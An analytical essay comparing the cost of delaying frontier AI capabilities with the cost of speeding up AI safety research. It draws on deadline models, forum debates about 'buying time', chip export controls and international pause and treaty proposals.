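# What it costs to delay AI capabilities by a year, and what it costs to gain a year of safety research

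## Two ways to gain a year, and how to price them

AI safety research studies how to build advanced AI systems that do what people intend, and how to tell whether a system is safe to build or release. It includes both technical work and work on policy and governance. Capability research, which makes AI systems able to do more, receives far more funding. Many researchers worry that capability research will produce systems able to kill or disempower humanity before anyone has learned to control them.

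If the problem is a shortage of time, there are two ways to gain more. One is capability delay, which means that AI systems of a given capability arrive later than they would have. Governments pursue it through controls on AI chips and laws on frontier AI (the most capable systems at a given time, and the work of building them), and companies pursue it by holding back their own models. The other is safety acceleration, which means that safety research reaches a given state sooner than it would have. Funders pursue it by training researchers, making grants and paying for compute (the computing power of AI chips).

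In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) complained that people who feared extinction from AI had mostly dismissed slowing it down as too ambitious, while enthusiastically taking on equally daunting problems in technical safety. She wanted them to be equally ambitious about both. She also suspected that people tended to treat any delay short of a permanent one as worthless. Real delays have a finite length, so they can be priced.

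### The deadline model

A model with two dates shows why delaying AI capabilities and speeding up safety research can substitute for each other. Let S be the date when safety researchers know how to make a dangerous system safe, and C the date when somebody builds a system that would be catastrophic without that knowledge. Things go well if S comes before C, so only the margin, C minus S, matters. If the research would finish in 2033 and the dangerous system would arrive in 2032, the margin is minus one year. Delaying the system by two years or finishing the research two years early would make the margin plus one year.

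Nobody knows either date, but a year gained on one still helps as much as a year gained on the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best guess for the margin is minus one year and that the possible values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years. The research then has about a 37% chance of finishing in time. One more year of margin raises this to 50%, whichever date has moved. The extra year helps less from a worse starting point, though still equally for both dates. From a best guess of minus six years, it raises the chance only from about 2% to 5%.

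Delaying capabilities by a year and gaining a year of safety research would both widen the margin by twelve months, but either might cost a hundred times as much as the other.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, makes the case for delay in much the same terms in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He argues that safety progress takes time, and that developers without enough of it at each stage will fail at the next. He thinks human researchers are "too scarce and slow" and that AI systems could do much of the research, but that delay would still be needed because the automated researchers would also need time.

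A more serious difficulty is that delaying frontier AI may also delay safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes a race to build human-level AI, but presents the opposing argument that safety researchers may need frontier systems to make progress, because results from weaker systems may not carry over to stronger ones and because capable systems can themselves do safety research. If a year's delay sets safety research back by four months, the margin grows by only eight months, so each month of margin takes a month and a half of delay. If safety research depended completely on frontier systems, delay would add no margin. That seems unlikely, since researchers could spend a pause studying existing systems, but partial dependence is easy to believe and hard to measure.

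*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a formal model related to the deadline model. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed), while a safety threshold advances at a fixed speed between zero and one. The leading firm's capability creates no risk until it passes the threshold. After that, disaster can strike at any moment, with a hazard (the chance per unit of time, given that disaster hasn't happened yet) that never falls as the gap widens. If safety advances at half of full speed, a firm that races for one year from the threshold needs a one-year pause to let safety catch up. The risk continues throughout the pause because existing systems are still ahead of what anyone can make safe.

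Fudenberg and Koh also find that faster safety progress widens the range of conditions in which self-interested firms hold back. Money spent on accelerating safety research might therefore bring some delay too, so the two may not be purely competing for funds. But mutual racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. Their model takes the speed of safety progress as given, so it leaves out the cost of raising it.

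### What a year costs, and to whom

The useful figure for a decision is the marginal cost, the cost of gaining the next month, not the average cost of the months gained so far. The next month may be very expensive even when the average cost is low, because early money in a field tends to go to the people who were keenest to join it.

The burden can fall on donors, governments, companies or the public. Donors fund grants. Governments pay for officials, enforcement and sometimes subsidies. Companies lose sales when a rule, or their own caution, keeps a product off the market. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, lost sales are the only cost of a pause, because development costs the firms nothing. The public waits longer for benefits, for instance when a medicine that AI would have helped to find in 2030 arrives in 2031. Carlsmith, who favours being able to restrain AI development, accepts that this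 delay is a real loss for people alive now.

The cost of gaining a year therefore depends on whose money is counted. A donor might spend $20 million campaigning for a law that costs companies billions. Comparisons of delay with research go wrong when they count only the donor's share of one but the full cost of the other.

Most attempts to gain a year can also fail, so the comparison needs an expected year: the length of the delay or gain multiplied by the chance that the spending brings it about. The price follows:

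price per expected year = cost ÷ (change in probability × years gained)

If the $20 million campaign raises the chance of a law from 10% to 15%, and the law would delay dangerous AI by one year, the campaign buys 0.05 expected years at $400 million per expected year. Only the change in probability counts. If the law had been 90% likely before the campaign, the donor could have claimed credit for at most a tenth of the delay, however long.

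Counting expected years overstates the value of unlikely but long delays. On the bell curve above, a guaranteed extra year of margin raises the chance of success from 37% to 50%. A one-in-ten chance of a ten-year delay also adds one expected year, but it raises the chance only to 43%, because much of the delay would come after the research had finished. The overstatement is small for gains of a year or less.

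### The break-even price

The numbers in this illustration are also invented. A field of 1,000 equally able researchers has four years left before dangerous AI arrives, and each researcher costs $300,000 a year. The field can gain a fifth year's worth of work through a one-year delay, or by growing enough to do five years' work in four.

How much larger the field must be depends on the returns exponent, which describes how research output rises with the number of researchers. At an exponent of 1, twice as many researchers do twice the work. At 0.5, they do about 1.4 times the work, because some duplicate each other's work or wait for the same results. To raise output by a quarter, the field must grow by a factor of 1.25^(1/exponent).

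| Returns exponent | Researchers needed | Growth of the field | Extra cost over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | 25% | $300 million |
| 0.75 | 1,347 | 35% | $416 million |
| 0.5 | 1,563 | 56% | $675 million |
| 0.25 | 2,441 | 144% | $1.73 billion |

At an exponent of 1, gaining a year costs one year of the original field's payroll, however much time is left. Below 1, the cost rises as the deadline nears. At 0.5, the extra year costs $675 million with four years left, $750 million with two and $900 million with one. Each further year gained also costs more than the last. At an exponent of 0.5, doing six years' work in four would cost an extra $1.5 billion, including $825 million for the second extra year. The $750 million average would therefore mislead anyone deciding whether to pay for that second year.

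These estimates assume that the new people start immediately and do good work from their first day. If they contribute nothing in the first of the four years because they are still learning, the cost rises to $400 million at an exponent of 1 and to about $930 million at 0.5. The formula also doesn't account for work that can't be sped up, such as an experiment that has to run for a year.

A donor who wants the margin to grow should prefer delay only if a year of it costs that donor less than a year of extra research. At $400 million per expected year, the campaign costs more than hiring if the exponent is 1 and less if it is 0.5. To match hiring, $20 million spent on the campaign must raise the chance of the law by about 6.7 percentage points if the exponent is 1, but by only 3 points if it is 0.5. Few people could say with confidence whether a campaign had raised the chance by 3 points or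 by 6.7.

### The size of the two efforts

The hypothetical field of 1,000 is close to the real one. The latest headcount, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), estimates about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with roughly 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, governance, advocacy and similar work. Its compiler listed organisations, looked at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and research output, and made an intuitive guess for each. At the large AI companies, the count includes teams that work full time on safety but omits staff who work on it part time, which makes it too low there. Elsewhere it is too high. An employee of the research centre CFI pointed out that the list includes 25 people there whose work ranges across AI ethics and the humanities. The compiler's earlier figure for 2022, about 400, is also open to dispute.

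Technical staff grew by about 21% a year on this count. The 25% expansion in the illustration is only slightly larger, but it would have to come on top of that growth. The count also leaves out many researchers who publish on safety but don't belong to the dedicated field. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of accepted papers at the three main machine-learning conferences in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, based on a language model's sorting of titles and abstracts. Most of the 2026 safety papers had no verified link to a known safety organisation or funder.

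AI safety funding has grown faster than the number of people in the field. The entries in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a directory last updated on 1 November 2026, add up to about $570 million in grants for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026. The directory covers only grantmakers, so these totals omit government programmes and AI companies' spending on their own safety teams. Many entries are best guesses, some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another, and the 2026 figures are partly plans. They include $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not yet published a list of the grants behind that estimate.

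More than half of the total comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) lists commitments to technical AI safety, security and the training of new people of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and a projected total of over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August. Manifund's 2025 figure for the same funder is higher, at $409 million, because it counts two grant funds in full.

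Expected giving for 2026 is nearly three times the $675 million that the illustration spreads over four years, so if the field fails to grow by half, a shortage of donations is unlikely to be the reason. Coefficient Giving says its work is limited mainly by its own staff time, and that there are more promising projects than people available to do them. It now encourages grantees to budget for higher salaries and more compute. If that is what it takes to attract more researchers, each additional one probably costs more than $300,000 a year, even if that figure is about right as an average.

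Far more money goes into AI capabilities than into safety. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, puts private investment in AI in the United States at $285.9 billion in 2025. That is about 500 times what the grantmakers gave to safety that year. American public contracts and grants for AI totalled roughly $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024. The 500-fold ratio is loose, because the investment figure covers many kinds of AI businesses in a single country, while the safety figure leaves out AI companies' own safety teams. But even if the ratio is ten times too high, spending on capabilities is still about fifty times spending on safety.

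The same imbalance widens the gap between what delay costs a donor and what it costs everyone. If a year's delay cost American investors 1% (another invented figure) of their 2025 outlay, they would lose about $2.9 billion, more than four times the cost of hiring the extra researchers at an exponent of 0.5. A donor who secured that delay with a $20 million campaign would bear none of that loss, but a government that counted it would find the extra researchers cheaper.

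## Early estimates of which lever is cheaper

Before donors gave to AI safety on today's scale, people in the field posted rough estimates comparing delay with research on internet forums. Three of the best-known estimates, two counting people and one counting dollars, gave very different answers.

### The proposal to buy time

In November 2022, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez published *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* on LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety community debates. They were writing for alignment researchers, who work on the technical problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. They estimated that about 20% of these researchers were already trying to buy time, and they wanted 40–60% to do so. Among people who recruit for the field, they wanted 20–40% to buy time, up from about 10%.

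Most of the work they had in mind was persuasion. They suggested conferences and conversations with staff at AI companies, tests to expose dangerous behaviour before a model's release, and papers that turned abstract worries into experiments. They thought companies would slow down once their staff took the danger seriously and had something concrete to do about it.

The appeal of buying time was that a year's delay gives every safety researcher another year, including the few best, who might each be worth 50 to 100 median researchers. Someone with middling research talent could therefore do more good by giving those few more time than by doing research. In a footnote, Larsen and colleagues estimated that an hour spent on buying time would yield 1.5 to 5 quality-adjusted hours of alignment research. They didn't show how they got this estimate, and they said they were revising it.

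### How much delay one person must cause

Wasil also posted the proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum. Under Akash's copy, a commenter called Emrik worked out a simple rule. Suppose n years remain before dangerous AI arrives and p equally able researchers are working on safety. One of them who stays in research contributes n researcher-years. One who leaves and delays dangerous AI by m years gives all p researchers m more years, or m × p researcher-years in total. Delay is the better choice if

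m > n/p

With ten years left and 300 researchers, n/p is about 12 days. That seems a low bar for ten years' work. Emrik at first called the argument probably the most important thing they had read on the forum, but later added a note saying they had become substantially less optimistic.

The footnote's figures follow the same rule. In a field of 300, an hour spent on delay must postpone dangerous AI by 18 seconds to a minute to match an hour that yields 1.5 to 5 research hours. For one person working ten years, that adds up to 18 to 61 days, if every hour is equally valuable.

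The threshold is 12 days if each researcher adds as much as the last. If the returns exponent is 0.5, one more person raises the field's output by only half of 1/300, so the threshold falls to six days.

Talent changes the bar much more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one researcher in 100 does as much as 100 median ones, and that everybody else is median. A median researcher then needs to cause only about six days of delay, but a top one needs to cause about 20 months. This supports the advice of Larsen and colleagues that people with a chance of being among the best should stay in research. They thought that six to twelve months of trying would usually show whether someone had a reasonable chance, but that even among the top tenth of junior researchers it was extremely hard to predict who would turn out to be exceptional.

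Delay also becomes easier to justify as the safety field grows, because each new researcher benefits from any delay. Recruiting researchers and delaying capabilities therefore partly support each other, even when they compete for the same people.

However, m is the average delay over all possible outcomes, including some that speed AI up. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that telling people how powerful AI will be mostly makes them want a part in building it. He also thought that safety-minded people who had joined AI companies to gain influence had mainly helped to build AI faster. On the other forum, Max Clarke pointed out that a failed research project does little harm, whereas clumsy outreach can turn machine-learning researchers against later outreach. RobertM answered that research can backfire too, and gave OpenAI as the leading example of an effort that began with safety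 in mind and ended up advancing capabilities.

Even a small chance of backfiring means that the outreach careers that don't backfire must delay dangerous AI by much more. If one career in ten brought it forward by three months, the other nine would each have to delay it by about 24 days for all ten to average a 12-day delay.

### Thirty thousand people on the other side

Linch, another commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, had a strong intuition in favour of buying time but a more quantitative intuition against it. The second was based on about 300 people working on alignment and perhaps 30,000 on capabilities, which implies that slowing AI should be about 100 times less efficient per person than doing safety research. Cancelling out one capabilities researcher for ten years removes a 30,000th of the field's work over that time, or about three hours. Joining the safety researchers for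 ten years adds a 300th of their field's work, or again about 12 days.

Emrik replied that having more capability researchers lowers the chance of success for both delay and safety research, so their number should cancel out of the comparison. Linch thought that capability researchers wouldn't resist both equally. If a safety technique were as easy to add as free software, the companies would probably adopt it and might even welcome it. Stopping AI development would take something away from everyone with a stake in it, and there are more such people every year.

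Linch was right about the resistance, but the two calculations don't conflict. Emrik's rule gives the delay that a person must cause, n/p. With c capability researchers, offsetting the work of one of them for n years causes a delay of n/c. So a person with n years of research left should leave safety research to work on delay only if they can offset the work of more than c/p capability researchers for those n years. This threshold doesn't depend on n. In 2022 c/p was 100, so a person who persuaded 100 capability researchers to quit for good would only break even. If the companies replaced half of them with equally good people, the person would have to persuade 200.

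Very few people could do that one conversation at a time. A LessWrong reader doubted that anyone could easily stop so many people from doing what they had strong incentives to do, and thought doubling the small safety field would be easier. The technical side of the field doubled over the next three years, from about 300 people to about 600.

This arithmetic does not apply to a law or an agreement, because these bind employers. If a rule makes every developer spend a month testing a model before training the next one, the delay is one month whether the developers employ 3,000 people or 300,000, so c no longer matters and only Emrik's rule applies. In a field of 300 researchers, a month's delay is worth 25 researcher-years. Securing it would be worth 20 years of work, but not if the work had only a one-in-five chance of success, because the expected gain would then be five researcher-years.

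A large industry can still make the law harder to pass, since more staff and more investors mean more opposition. Emrik answered that any rule that does pass also applies to more people when the industry is larger.

Campaigns to persuade the heads of companies fall in between. One executive's decision can hold back thousands of staff, but it leaves rivals free to carry on. Larsen and colleagues guessed that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and a few others were more than six months ahead of less cautious competitors. If the lead was only slightly longer than that, a slowdown by those companies alone could gain little more than six months before others caught up.

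The proposal had little to offer on laws, and Larsen and colleagues admitted that they had thought less about governments. A LessWrong commenter called Mau responded that the United States government spends about $1.5 trillion a year at its discretion and has legal authority over the leading companies. Mau added that it could also change antitrust law, which might otherwise prevent competitors from agreeing to slow down. Jan Kulveit argued more harshly that the proposal had reinvented AI governance under another name, and that anyone it persuaded to switch was probably a poor fit for the hardest work of buying time.

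### The same sums with current headcounts

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts roughly 600 technical safety researchers. With that number, and still assuming ten years to go, the bar falls from 12 days to six. Including the roughly 500 people in policy and advocacy lowers it to about three. One commenter on the analysis noticed that its compiler had repeatedly revised past figures upward, and suggested the true current number might be 50–100% higher. If there are 1,200 technical researchers, the bar is again about three days.

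The relevant number of researchers could also be much smaller. *PSA*, a forum post by two safety researchers, argues that there isn't much work that unarguably tries to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If only 100 people do the work that has to finish in time, the bar rises to 37 days. Each additional researcher is more valuable when so few people do this work, so this correction favours research over delay.

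Capability researchers are harder to count, and the estimates differ more than a hundredfold. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026) found more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, of whom about 373 worked full time on safety. That total counts employees, not just researchers, and Epoch AI's *AI companies* cautions that OpenAI's staff figures include many support workers whose counterparts at Google might not count as AI staff.

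*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* guesses that there are 100,000 capability researchers worldwide. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that 519,000 people in the United States were designing, training, adapting or deploying AI systems in March 2026. The broadest count, in interface's *Talent in, talent out*, covers more than 1.6 million technical AI professionals worldwide but excludes China's domestic workforce.

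Linch's guess also needs updating. A commenter on the field-growth analysis estimated that capability staff grows 30–40% a year. At that rate, 30,000 people in 2022 would have increased to between 66,000 and 82,000 by 2025.

| Who counts as working on capabilities | Number | Delay from cancelling out one person for ten years | People to cancel out, with 600 safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff at four leading companies (Olson) | 11,000 | 8 hours | 18 |
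| Linch's guess, brought up to 2025 | 66,000–82,000 | 64–80 minutes | 110–137 |
| Researchers worldwide (*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*) | 100,000 | 53 minutes | 167 |
| AI developers in the United States (CSET) | 519,000 | 10 minutes | 865 |
| Technical AI professionals outside China (interface) | 1.6 million | 3 minutes | 2,667 |

The company count is the most relevant to Linch's argument. Most of the 519,000 people in CSET's estimate could change careers without slowing frontier AI, because they build ordinary products on top of other people's models. But even 18 is a lot of people for one persuader to cancel out, and by Linch's own measure the ratio has become slightly worse since 2022.

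Headcount is also becoming a poorer measure of capability work. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently doubled about every month, and that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. As software and chips do more of the work, one person's departure probably removes a smaller share of it.

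### Five trillion dollars against $1.6 billion a year

In November 2024, *Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?* tried the comparison in dollars. It uses a formula for alignment progress:

A = T × √N

Here T is the time available and N is the number of trained experts. The square root is a rough guess, equivalent to a returns exponent of 0.5.

If regulation made superintelligence take twice as long to arrive, the number of experts might also double in the extra time, making progress 2 × √2, or about 2.8, times as great. Funding alone would have to increase the number of experts eightfold to match this, since √8 is also about 2.8. The essay puts safety spending at up to $0.2 billion a year, so an eightfold increase would bring it to up to $1.6 billion. *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, Lee's open letter asking governments for more safety funding, gives the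 same range of $0.1–0.2 billion for the whole world.

Doubling the time might mean a ten-year delay, costing AI companies $5 trillion in expected value. The essay doesn't derive this figure, though it notes that four technology companies were already spending $235 billion a year on infrastructure, mostly for AI. Such a delay would also require both the United States and China to give up the race. A request for $1.6 billion a year didn't seem impossible next to an American military budget of $800 billion.

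The $5,000 billion is a total, whereas the $1.6 billion is a yearly amount. The essay's delay implies that ten years were left. Over those ten years, the extra funding adds up to $14 billion, which is still only about 1/360 of the $5,000 billion.

The comparison also makes delay look better than it should, because it counts a doubling of experts as a benefit of regulation, even though those experts would have to be paid. Without them, doubling the time only doubles progress. Achieving the same gain without the delay would take four times as many experts, at an extra cost of $6 billion over ten years.

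The difference is even larger for a single year. Going from ten years to eleven raises progress by 10%. If progress grows with the square root of the number of experts, 21% more experts would achieve the same, at a cost of about $420 million over the decade. The extra year would cost $500 billion, a tenth of the $5,000 billion.

These estimates count the costs to everyone. A campaigner deciding what to work on over the next year instead needs to know how hard it is to get a government to fund safety research or regulate AI. One reader of the essay made this point, noting that funding and regulation draw on separate pools of resources and compete only for advocates' effort.

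In a separate forum thread on that question, one participant thought that a serious halt to AI could easily cost $3 trillion of economic value within a few years, which made time "dramatically more expensive" to get than funding. The other agreed that time was harder to get, but thought a government would more readily give up $3 trillion of future output than spend $3 trillion on safety, and suggested that spending $1 might be about as hard as sacrificing $10 to $100 of future economic value through regulation.

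This exchange rate narrows the gap but doesn't close it. At ten to one, the $5,000 billion delay is as hard to get as $500 billion of public spending, and at 100 to one it is as hard to get as $50 billion. Both are well above $14 billion. Delay would be easier to ask for only if governments minded a dollar of spending more than about 360 times as much as a dollar of lost company value. The participant who proposed the rate also concluded that safety funding was then so small that raising it might still be the easiest step.

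Funding has since grown to about the level proposed in the essay. Manifund's directory already lists more than $1.6 billion in giving for 2026, although it doesn't cover quite the same spending as the 2024 estimate. The number of experts has certainly not grown eightfold. At the technical field's 21% annual growth, it would have risen by a little under half in two years. Taking the square root gives about 21% more progress, compared with 180% for an eightfold increase. The essay's price for research depends on wrongly treating money and trained people as equivalent.

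### Researchers who do not add up

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment nonprofit, thinks new researchers, even trained ones, shorten the work a little on average, because different paths to a solution have different lengths. *Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?* quotes him as expecting the saving to be "not necessarily very much, and not linearly".

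Adding researchers might save little time, as an invented example shows. Suppose each researcher follows a separate path to the solution, each path is equally likely to take any length of time from eight to twelve years, and the work is over when the first researcher finishes. Ten researchers would need about eight years and four months on average, and a thousand would need eight years and a day or two. Multiplying the field by 100 saves about four months, while a year's delay always adds a full year.

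If dangerous AI were seven years away, no amount of hiring would be enough to finish the safety research in time, but delaying AI by slightly more than a year would be.

Larsen and colleagues had the same worry when they called serial time a possible bottleneck. In serial research, each step has to wait for the one before. A reader complained of being unable to tell serial alignment research from any other kind, and nobody had shown how much alignment research is serial.

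One participant in the thread about the exchange rate made the opposite assumption, that every inventor has the same chance of finding the answer on any given day, however long they have already been looking. Doubling the number of inventors would then halve the average time to find it, so research would speed up in proportion to the number of people. The participant thought that engineering, unlike invention, gains little from extra people.

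The essay's square root falls between these cases, and its estimate of what research would cost depends heavily on that choice. To match the effect of doubling the time, the field must grow fourfold at a returns exponent of 0.5, 16-fold at 0.25 and about 1,000-fold at 0.1. At the essay's 2024 spending level, a thousandfold increase would cost about $200 billion a year, or $2,000 billion over the decade. The delay would still cost more, at $5,000 billion, but a thousandfold increase would take several hundred thousand alignment researchers, more than the field could recruit in ten years on any budget.

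## Controls on AI chips

A company without chips can't train a model, however many researchers it employs. Training a frontier model takes hundreds of thousands of chips, and only a handful of companies can make them, so a government that controls the supply can slow AI without persuading the people who build it. The United States has used this power against China since October 2022. Newer proposals would use it to slow AI in every country at once.

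### What the export controls have bought

American controls restrict sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the machinery for making them. Taxpayers fund the officials who issue licences and chase smugglers, and chip makers give up sales. Chip makers lose less than the value of these sales, because they save the cost of making the unsold chips, and a company with more orders than it can fill can sell the chips to other customers.

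The ChinaTalk newsletter article *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* collects the main estimates of how far China trails the US. Epoch AI puts the average gap at about seven months, based on when models are publicly released. The article adds about two months because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

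The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated the gap from compute instead. The leading American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad. That advantage alone should put the American labs about 13 months ahead, based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past. The institute thinks Chinese labs recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. That leaves a gap of 6.5 months, close to Epoch's seven, though the evidence on distillation is scarce and comes partly from a single company's experiments.

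None of these numbers measures the effect of the controls. American companies have far more money, so they would have had more chips anyway. They probably also have the best researchers, and they pay a premium for new training data that Chinese labs can buy much more cheaply a few months later. Measuring the effect of the controls would require knowing how many chips the Chinese labs would have bought without them.

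A sixteenfold compute gap is four doublings, so the institute's estimate implies that each doubling adds roughly 3.25 months to the lead, if every doubling adds the same amount. The last column of the table assumes that distillation cancels half of the lead that the controls add.

| If the controls widened the compute gap by a factor of | Months added to the lead | Months left after distillation |
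|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.25 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 3.25 |
| 8 | 9.75 | 4.9 |
| 16 | 13 | 6.5 |

The last row attributes the entire gap to the controls, which would be right only if Chinese labs would otherwise have had as many chips as American labs. The first two rows are more plausible.

Chinese labs also get around the controls by obtaining American chips through smugglers and foreign cloud companies. In June 2026, ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* discussed gaps in the controls with Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official. These included a loophole for overseas subsidiaries and a still wide-open gap concerning foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs.

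Better protection of American models might add as many months to China's lag as the chip rules have. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences, which include hiding its models' full reasoning, have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. If that reduction lasted, and if distillation has been saving China 6.5 months, China would fall nearly 13 months behind with no change in the chip rules. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the defences.

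Some of the months gained may be temporary, because the controls give China a reason to make its own chips. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that China has been trying to bring the whole supply chain inside its borders because the United States and its allies have shut it out. He thinks it has probably come closer to doing so than any other country. China can build the second-best type of lithography machine, which prints circuits onto chips, but it still needs foreign components, and it has less AI hardware in total than OpenAI. This doesn't show how much the controls sped up China's effort, since it wanted its own chip industry long before 2022.

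### Why delaying China doesn't delay the frontier

The deadline model depends on when anyone first builds a dangerous system. As long as American companies are ahead, slowing Chinese companies doesn't change that date. It could even make the date earlier, because when chip factories are working at full capacity, a chip that can't go to China may go to an American lab instead.

The controls can still gain time indirectly, because a country with a longer lead can pause for longer before its rival catches up. Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to extend its lead partly for this reason and partly to improve its negotiating position (*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*).

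Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how long such a pause could last. A follower advances through its own research and through ideas that spread from the leader. When the leader stops, fewer new ideas are left to pick up as the gap closes, so catching up takes longer than the original lag:

catch-up time ÷ lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

Here u is the follower's progress from the leader's ideas divided by its progress from its own research, at the moment the leader stops. If u is 3.9, the ratio of catch-up time to the initial lag is about 2, so a follower six months behind needs about a year to catch up.

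In Gan's example, the follower has much less compute than the leader. If it had the same amount and were still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. The compute gap therefore lets the leader pause for about 7.6 months longer, though the controls account for only part of that gap. Gan's numbers are illustrative, and the 12 months comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think an American pause would gain only about six months.

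This time delays frontier AI only if the United States uses it to pause. Suppose the controls have added 3.25 months to a possible pause, and the pause has a 10% chance of happening (an invented figure). Four years of controls have then added about 0.027 expected years of frontier delay. For every $1 billion a year that the controls cost, an expected year of delay costs about $148 billion, or about $30 billion if the chance of a pause is 50%. However, the United States adopted the controls largely for military reasons, so it would be unfair to attribute their full cost to frontier delay.

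Slowing American labs also slows Chinese labs, which then have fewer new American models to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that if the United States restricted its own labs, it would probably still lead, though by less. That weakens one of the main objections to domestic pacing rules.

### Three plans to hold everyone back

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause". Factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and would instead make inference-only chips, which run finished models to answer users' requests. Some of these chips would have an approved model's design and weights (the numbers it learned in training) built into the circuits. As the new chips came into use, governments would phase out the older ones. Three of the researchers, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, wrote in Mint that the pause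 could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

The plan relies on the chip industry having few suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, each of which takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes to ship, and a single German company makes their mirrors. Governments would also have to find and register the chips that already exist, but Fithian points out that businesses have to report expensive equipment to claim tax deductions. He estimates that training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, which would be hard to disguise as ordinary use by customers.

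The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* would let AI advance further before stopping. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, the two governments take joint control of new chips, track down about 98.5% of existing ones and move them to data centres that each side can audit. They then raise a shared ceiling on capabilities at the same pace. In the mid-2030s they pause at the level of the best human experts and use AI systems of that level to work on alignment.

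The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sets the lowest ceiling on training compute. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation) and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit. Because better algorithms would make models trained under the limit steadily more capable, the treaty also bans some research. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. These restrictions could last for decades.

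Both superpowers would have to join any of these plans. Scher and colleagues think an agreement between the two countries without global enforcement would hold for only a couple of years before the next country caught up.

### What the inspectors would need

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that checks on chips couldn't stop work in a secret data centre, although they would stop new algorithms from being used in the largest known ones. Bans on research are harder to enforce than bans on training because a model that can do the forbidden research needs relatively few chips to run. Inspectors would therefore need to monitor virtually all the relevant clusters.

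Even at a known site, someone has to prove that the chips are serving customers and not secretly training a new model. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on a forum for alignment researchers, describes three methods, at least one of which would have to work well. Inspectors could account for more than 95% of a chip's computation, wipe its memory every few minutes, or recompute its outputs so precisely that hidden messages could use less than 0.01% of the output channel. According to the post, no known prototype had met any of these standards. The Astral Codex Ten post forecasts suitable technology in one or two years, while Scher and colleagues propose starting with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips.

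If the methods fail, governments may have to switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm that they are off. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), this would make restraint much more expensive, because the chips would stop earning revenue from customers.

The hardwired pause would make the inspectors' job easier over time, because they wouldn't have to check whether the new chips were being used for training. Until those chips replaced the old ones, the plan would need the same checks as the others.

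### Who would pay

The inspections themselves look cheap. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, put the initial verification hardware for Plan A at single-digit billions of dollars, plus 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre. Spread over a ten-year delay, the initial hardware would cost less than $1 billion per year gained, which is in the same range as the $300 million to $1.7 billion estimated for a year of extra safety research in the 1,000-researcher illustration.

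The larger costs fall on companies and investors. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for up to $517 billion of compute in the eleven months to August 2026, much of it committed years ahead. A pause would waste less of that if the chips could keep serving customers. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, estimates that opening a 100-megawatt American data centre a year late costs its owner more than $500 million, over 5% of the centre's total value. If switching off a working centre cost about the same, idling 10 gigawatts for a year would cost about $50 billion.

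Under the hardwired pause, AI companies could keep running existing models, so they would keep their current income. They might even do well, because a ban on new models would shut out new competitors. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday warn that the companies could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them. Makers of training chips would lose their main product unless they switched to the new kind of chip.

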